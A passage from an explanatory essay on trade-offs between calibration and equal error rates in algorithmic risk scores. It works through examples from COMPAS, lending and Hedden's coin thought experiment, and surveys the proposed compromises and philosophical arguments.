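With a numerical outcome, the budget becomes the covariance between group 1's share at each outcome level and the average prediction error at that level. In the example, group 1's share is constant within each half, and the errors there run from −0.25 to 0.25, so they cancel. A yes-or-no outcome has only two levels, so errors can't cancel this way. For numerical outcomes, the mean squared error also no longer determines the budget, and a more accurate model can have a larger budget.

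Elzayn and Goldin give conditions under which the impossibility returns. As the outcome increases, group 1's share must either only rise or only fall, and the average prediction must never change faster than the outcome. The loan example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at the halfway point. The example is rather special because the lender can perfectly predict which half each borrower will be in. It is unclear how often real data come close to this.

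### How many models are nearly fair

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) offer the most optimistic reading of approximate fairness. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, they argue that models meeting several criteria at once are "abundant rather than rare". They considered yes-or-no classifiers and required false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values (PPV) to be close across groups. They rounded every rate to a whole percentage and used a solver to count the combinations that are arithmetically possible for given base rates.

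| Largest difference allowed | Base rates 50% and 50% | Base rates 40% and 50% | Base rates 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 574 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points | 1,538 | 106 | 12 |
| 5 points | 4,696 | 1,116 | 257 |
| 10 points | 13,500 | 8,264 | 2,269 |

The counts depend on the rounding, but the comparison between tolerances is valid. With a tolerance of 10 points, a moderate difference in base rates removes less than half of the combinations, while with a tolerance of 2 points it removes most of them. Error rates that are arithmetically possible may still not be achievable with the data available.

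Bell and colleagues then used five data sets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh, and census data from New York. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a grouping such as sex or race, they searched for a set of k people to label positive such that each group's three rates were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They used ratios here because a 5-point tolerance would treat rates of 0.2% and 4% as close. In the main runs, 30% of the people selected had to be false positives. The search succeeded for every k in 15 pairings, for only some k in 14, and for no k in three. In the first 15, base rates differed by at most 11.4 points.

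However, the search used the true outcomes. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, some model could select it, even if only by looking each person up in a list. They leave open, for later work, whether a model could find such a set from features alone.

Their criteria are also Chouldechova's, which are weaker than the theorem's. Suppose that, in the two groups of 1,000 with base rates of 50% and 32%, a classifier gives these positive labels:

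| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive class, labelled positive | 100 of 500 | 64 of 320 |
| Negative class, labelled positive | 33 of 500 | 38 of 680 |
| False negative rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| PPV | 75% | 63% |
| Positive-class share of those labelled negative | 46% | 29% |

All three of Bell and colleagues' ratios fall between 0.8 and 1.2. But calibration fails badly, because the rate of positive outcomes among people with a negative label is quite different in the two groups. If we gave each label a separate calibrated score in each group, the weighted balance gap would be 0.17 by the formula above.

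Groups' false negative rates can easily have a ratio close to 1 when a programme selects few people. If it selects 10% of the positive class in one group and 5% in the other, the false negative rates are 90% and 95%, a ratio close to 1, even though positive members of the first group are twice as likely to get a place. Bell and colleagues find that tighter limits on k can make fair solutions easier to reach, though they attribute this to the higher PPV of short lists.

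This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem, which rules out very little at tolerances of 5 or 10 points. For exactly calibrated scores, the weighted balance gap is at most the difference in base rates, so it is small when base rates are 3 points apart. When they are 10 points apart, keeping both balance gaps within 5 points requires a separation of at least 0.5, which would be hard for a tool like COMPAS to achieve.

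### Choosing a point in between

If some violation is unavoidable, one can still choose how to spread it across the conditions. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called FAIM. For each group, FAIM computes three adjusted versions of the scores, each designed to meet one of the conditions. It then computes a compromise between the three score distributions, using user-chosen weights that add up to 1, and moves each person's original score to the matching place in the compromise.

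Zehlike and colleagues first tried their method on 100,000 simulated loan applicants. Under the original scores, 99% of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group were wrongly turned down, compared with 0.2% in the other group. Weighting the three conditions equally changed these figures to 45% and 3.2%. It also raised overall accuracy from 85% to 88%, because the original scores had been so badly calibrated. On COMPAS, the method changed almost nothing. Only people near the cut-off between low and higher risk moved across it, and Zehlike and colleagues thought the underlying predictions were so poor that they recommended abandoning the model.

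The weights determine how close the compromise is to each adjusted version of the scores, but they do not directly determine how large the remaining violations are. Zehlike and colleagues could not rule out that some mixture makes all three violations worse at once, although they never saw this happen. They treat the choice of weights as a moral and legal one. For small, well-secured loans, where wrongly refusing credit may do more harm than a default, they suggest weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for balance among people who would repay and 0.15 for balance among people who would default.

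## Which condition to give up, and what each choice costs

Kleinberg and colleagues declined to say which condition to give up. They wanted to establish the trade-offs, and concluded only that almost any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticisms "on the grounds of bias". At the end of the paper, they suggest a compromise for cases where one kind of error is much worse than the other. A scorer could keep calibration and require balance only for the class where errors are worse. Other writers have argued for giving up particular conditions.

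### Keeping calibration

Suppose a court thinks that preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people. It should then detain everyone whose risk is at least 25%, because below that threshold it would have to detain more than four people to prevent one crime. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that fairness usually means applying the same threshold to everybody, based on the most accurate risk estimates available. Error rates are a poor test of whether a court does this, since they also depend on the risks of people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

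The two-bin population can illustrate one of their examples. If the court detains everyone in the high bin, group 1's false positive rate is 20% (100 of 500). Suppose the police then start arresting members of group 1 for minor drug offences, which brings in 500 more people with a risk of 0.2, and the court releases them all. The negative class grows by 400 to 900, and the false positive rate falls to 11% (100 of 900), although the court's rule is the same and group 1 is worse off.

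If the court wants equal false positive rates, it has to set a different risk threshold for each race. In the Broward County data, 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the most efficient way to equalise false positive rates is to detain Black defendants from a risk of 31% and white defendants from 17%. (Their paper prints these two figures the other way round but later describes the white threshold as the overly strict one.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

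Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalizing false positive rates in a court that detains 30% of defendants. Released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crime than under a single threshold, and 14% of the detainees would be people whom the single threshold would have released. But the single threshold detains 32% of the Black defendants who would not have committed a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones.

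Both papers stress that calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. A scorer who wants to protect white defendants can sort Black defendants carefully into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and give every white defendant 20%. These scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the court never detains a white defendant. Comparing false positive rates would expose the trick, which is a reason to keep measuring them even if one doesn't require them to be equal.

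Calibration can also require a scorer to use group membership openly. Among Broward defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. A score can be calibrated only to the outcome recorded in the data, so if heavier policing inflates arrests of Black people, the score overstates their risk of offending. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair risk scores, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they think the bias is smaller.

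### People and coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more radical argument for calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines 40 people who each receive a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and are randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor gives each person the number on their coin as a score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

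| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score, heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

No predictor could be expected to do better, and this one ignores the rooms. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and therefore that the balance conditions it violates can't be necessary for fairness. The imbalance arises because outcomes are easier to predict in room A, as they were for one group in the earlier example with equal base rates. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden tests, calibration is the only one not ruled out as necessary for fairness. Without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about a person depending on their group,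 which Hedden thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their group.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the argument for coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. As co-author Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, we can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, whereas a recidivism score rests on what other, similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think such predictions can be permissible, for instance to prevent a greater harm, but that they raise a question of fairness that predictions about coins do not. Balance might be necessary for such predictions, though they don't claim to have proved that it is.

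Hedden's second version of the example answers part of this reply. People scored by any calibrated algorithm for predicting recidivism or loan defaults are assigned to two rooms at random. Balance may fail between the rooms, and again nobody has suffered because of their room. But Hedden assumes that each score is the person's own probability of reoffending, which is hard to establish from data about others. Also, with many people in each room, random assignment would leave almost no imbalance. The gaps between Black and white defendants are large and did not come from random assignment. Hedden grants that race, unlike room membership, influences people's features and behaviour, and that imbalance can be evidence of unfairness. So I think the coin example is a good argument against treating imbalance as proof of bias, but a much weaker argument for ignoring it.

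Calibration has philosophical critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that in ordinary hiring, without algorithms, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different.

### Calibration plus one error rate

Pleiss and colleagues, who include Kleinberg and Raghavan, worked out when the compromise from the original paper is possible. They use the method described earlier, which withholds information about a random share of one group and scores those people at the group's base rate. The required share is the gap between the two groups' averages, divided by how far the affected group's average would move if all its members were scored at the base rate. If the required share is more than 1, the compromise is impossible.

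In the two-bin example, the negative class has an average score of 0.32 in group 1 and 0.235 in group 2. Raising group 2's average to 0.32 requires giving everyone in the group the base rate of 0.32, so the required share is 1 and the scores no longer distinguish between members of group 2. The gap between the positive classes also doubles, from 0.18 to 0.36. Pleiss and colleagues found the same side effect in income data, where matching the scores of high-earning men and women widened the gap between low-earning men and women.

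The compromise is impossible for COMPAS. In the calibrated scores built earlier from ProPublica's counts, the average score of the white negative class would have to rise from 0.36 to 0.48, but withholding information can raise it only to the base rate of 0.39. Pleiss and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own scores. The method worked well in one of their three experiments, which predicted heart disease in middle-aged and older patients and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. In that experiment, the two groups' weighted error rates were already nearly equal.

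Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It equalises errors by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it chooses whose predictions to worsen at random, so a defendant might lose the benefit of a clean record by chance. They also prove that no other calibrated method achieves the same equality with fewer errors. They suggest it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to try to partly satisfy both.

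### Keeping balance

Without calibration, both error rates can be equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed how in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Their method takes an existing score and turns it into decisions with a separate rule for each group, using lotteries where necessary. Applied to the two-bin example, it could give the following result:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
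| Detained from the bin scored 0.8 | 338 of 500 | 200 of 200 |
| Detained from the bin scored 0.2 | 0 of 500 | 65 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 46% | 46% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 65% |

The court releases 162 members of group 1 who each have an 80% risk and detains 65 members of group 2 who each have a 20% risk. Someone who knows the rule also has reason to interpret a detention differently depending on the person's group.

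The argument for accepting this loss starts from the harm that mistakes do to defendants. Chouldechova assumes that a high-risk label harms a defendant more than a low-risk one, and shows that unequal error rates then burden groups unequally. If the label meant 30 extra days in jail, then at ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who were not arrested again would spend an average of 13 extra days in jail, and white ones 7. Srebro said the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

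Hardt, Price and Srebro also argue that a decision-maker who must equalise error rates has a reason to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a higher false positive rate needn't come from worse data. They measured predictions in Broward County by AUC, the chance that a random reoffender scores above a random non-reoffender (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, despite the gap in false positive rates. They then closed that gap by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57. This is a good objection to equalising false positive rates alone, but it has less force against Hardt, Price and Srebro's full condition, because such poor scores would miss many more Black than white reoffenders.

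In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration is the wrong kind of condition. In Raghavan's summary, a calibrated score helps us form accurate beliefs, but fairness concerns what we do to people. Hellman prefers the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it may show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. ProPublica's counts give 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants, which might suggest that the tool's users worry less about wrongly detaining Black people.

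However, infra-marginality also affects the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the two-bin example, a court that detains everyone in the high bin applies the same standard to both groups, but makes one false positive per false negative in group 1 and one false positive per four false negatives in group 2. Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof, which seems right.

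### Separating scores from decisions

Hedden also distinguishes predictions from decisions, but uses the distinction to defend calibration. If a court's use of accurate scores has unjust effects, Hedden would change the court's thresholds or background social conditions before changing the scores. Beigang's *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* (2022) builds a formal framework on the same distinction. In this framework, the goal of prediction is accuracy and the goal of a decision is a good allocation, so each stage has its own fairness problem and needs its own solution. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also moved in this direction in a 2020 paper with Rambachan and Ludwig, where they argued for making algorithms as accurate as possible and expressing a preference for equity in how people use them.

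Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar's scores are one way to meet the two demands at different stages, since the scores are calibrated and the decisions made by applying a cut-off have equal error rates. The equal error rates depend on the decision-maker using the intended cut-off. In the earlier example, the people labelled positive scored 0.80 in group 1 and 0.65 in group 2. A judge who used a cut-off of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would detain nobody from group 2, while group 1's false positive rate would stay at 20%.

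A classifier can also refer some cases to a human. If it refers 375 of the 500 members of group 1 in the high bin, the rest of group 1 has the same mix of risks as group 2, and all three conditions hold among the people it scores. But everyone it refers belongs to group 1 and has an 80% risk. Raghavan notes that the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the human's decisions.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, propose equalising the base rates. They assume that people choose whether to comply with a rule, and that the choice depends on the consequences of being caught. Their procedure first equalises error rates with lotteries, much as Hardt, Price and Srebro do, and then adjusts the penalties or rewards for each group until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, a positive label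 is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. Suppose an inspector fines 60% of those who break a rule and, by mistake, 10% of those who follow it. Following the rule then saves a person half the fine on average. If compliance costs members of group 2 twice as much as members of group 1, group 2's fine must be twice as large to produce the same rate of compliance. Penn and Patty present this as a trade-off to make explicit, not as a recommendation. They point out that income-scaled fines and means-tested benefits already attach different consequences to the same decision, and that equal stakes are compatible with the other criteria in a broad set of cases. The approach doesn't help when people can't choose their class, as with carriers of a genetic disease.

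### Changing what predictions are for

Some critics think the choice between calibration and balance is the wrong debate. Sandra Mayson, a legal scholar, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that predictions based on a discriminatory past will distort decisions whatever the algorithm. She also argues that courts should stop treating risk as blame, and that a high score could be a reason to offer support. Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), would start with the inequalities, ask which reforms might reduce them, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Green accepts that these questions are politically contested. Raghavan adds that private companies may have neither the expertise nor the incentive to answer them.

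The impossibility results have also come up in litigation. Richardson, Schultz and Jacobson wrote a brief for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about Philadelphia's bail system. They opposed the use of actuarial risk assessment, partly because "different racial fairness metrics are currently irreconcilable". The word "currently" is too weak, since no future method will reconcile them either. But the theorem also applies to human judgement, so it gives no reason to prefer a judge's predictions to a tool's. It supports the brief only if the alternative is a bail system that relies less on predicting risk.

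The theorem still applies when scores are used to allocate help, because the proof doesn't depend on what happens to people after they are scored. But the harm may fall on a different group. Suppose the court in the two-bin example offers everyone in the high bin a place in a support programme instead of detaining them. The 100 members of group 1 who get a place without needing it lose little. The more harmful mistake is now overlooking people who would reoffend without support, which happens to 20% of the positive class in group 1 and 50% in group 2. The disadvantage has moved from group 1 to group 2, though no score has changed. Raghavan suggests that we may find such violations less troubling when the aim is to help. That is plausible if a missed offer of support is less bad than a wrongful detention, but less so when the help is scarce and valuable.

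Raghavan's January 2024 survey of these debates found that "no consensus has emerged" and that the right priority depends on the setting. Similarly, Penn and Patty wrote in April 2026 that people have largely stopped asking which rule is best and now ask which trade-off is acceptable.
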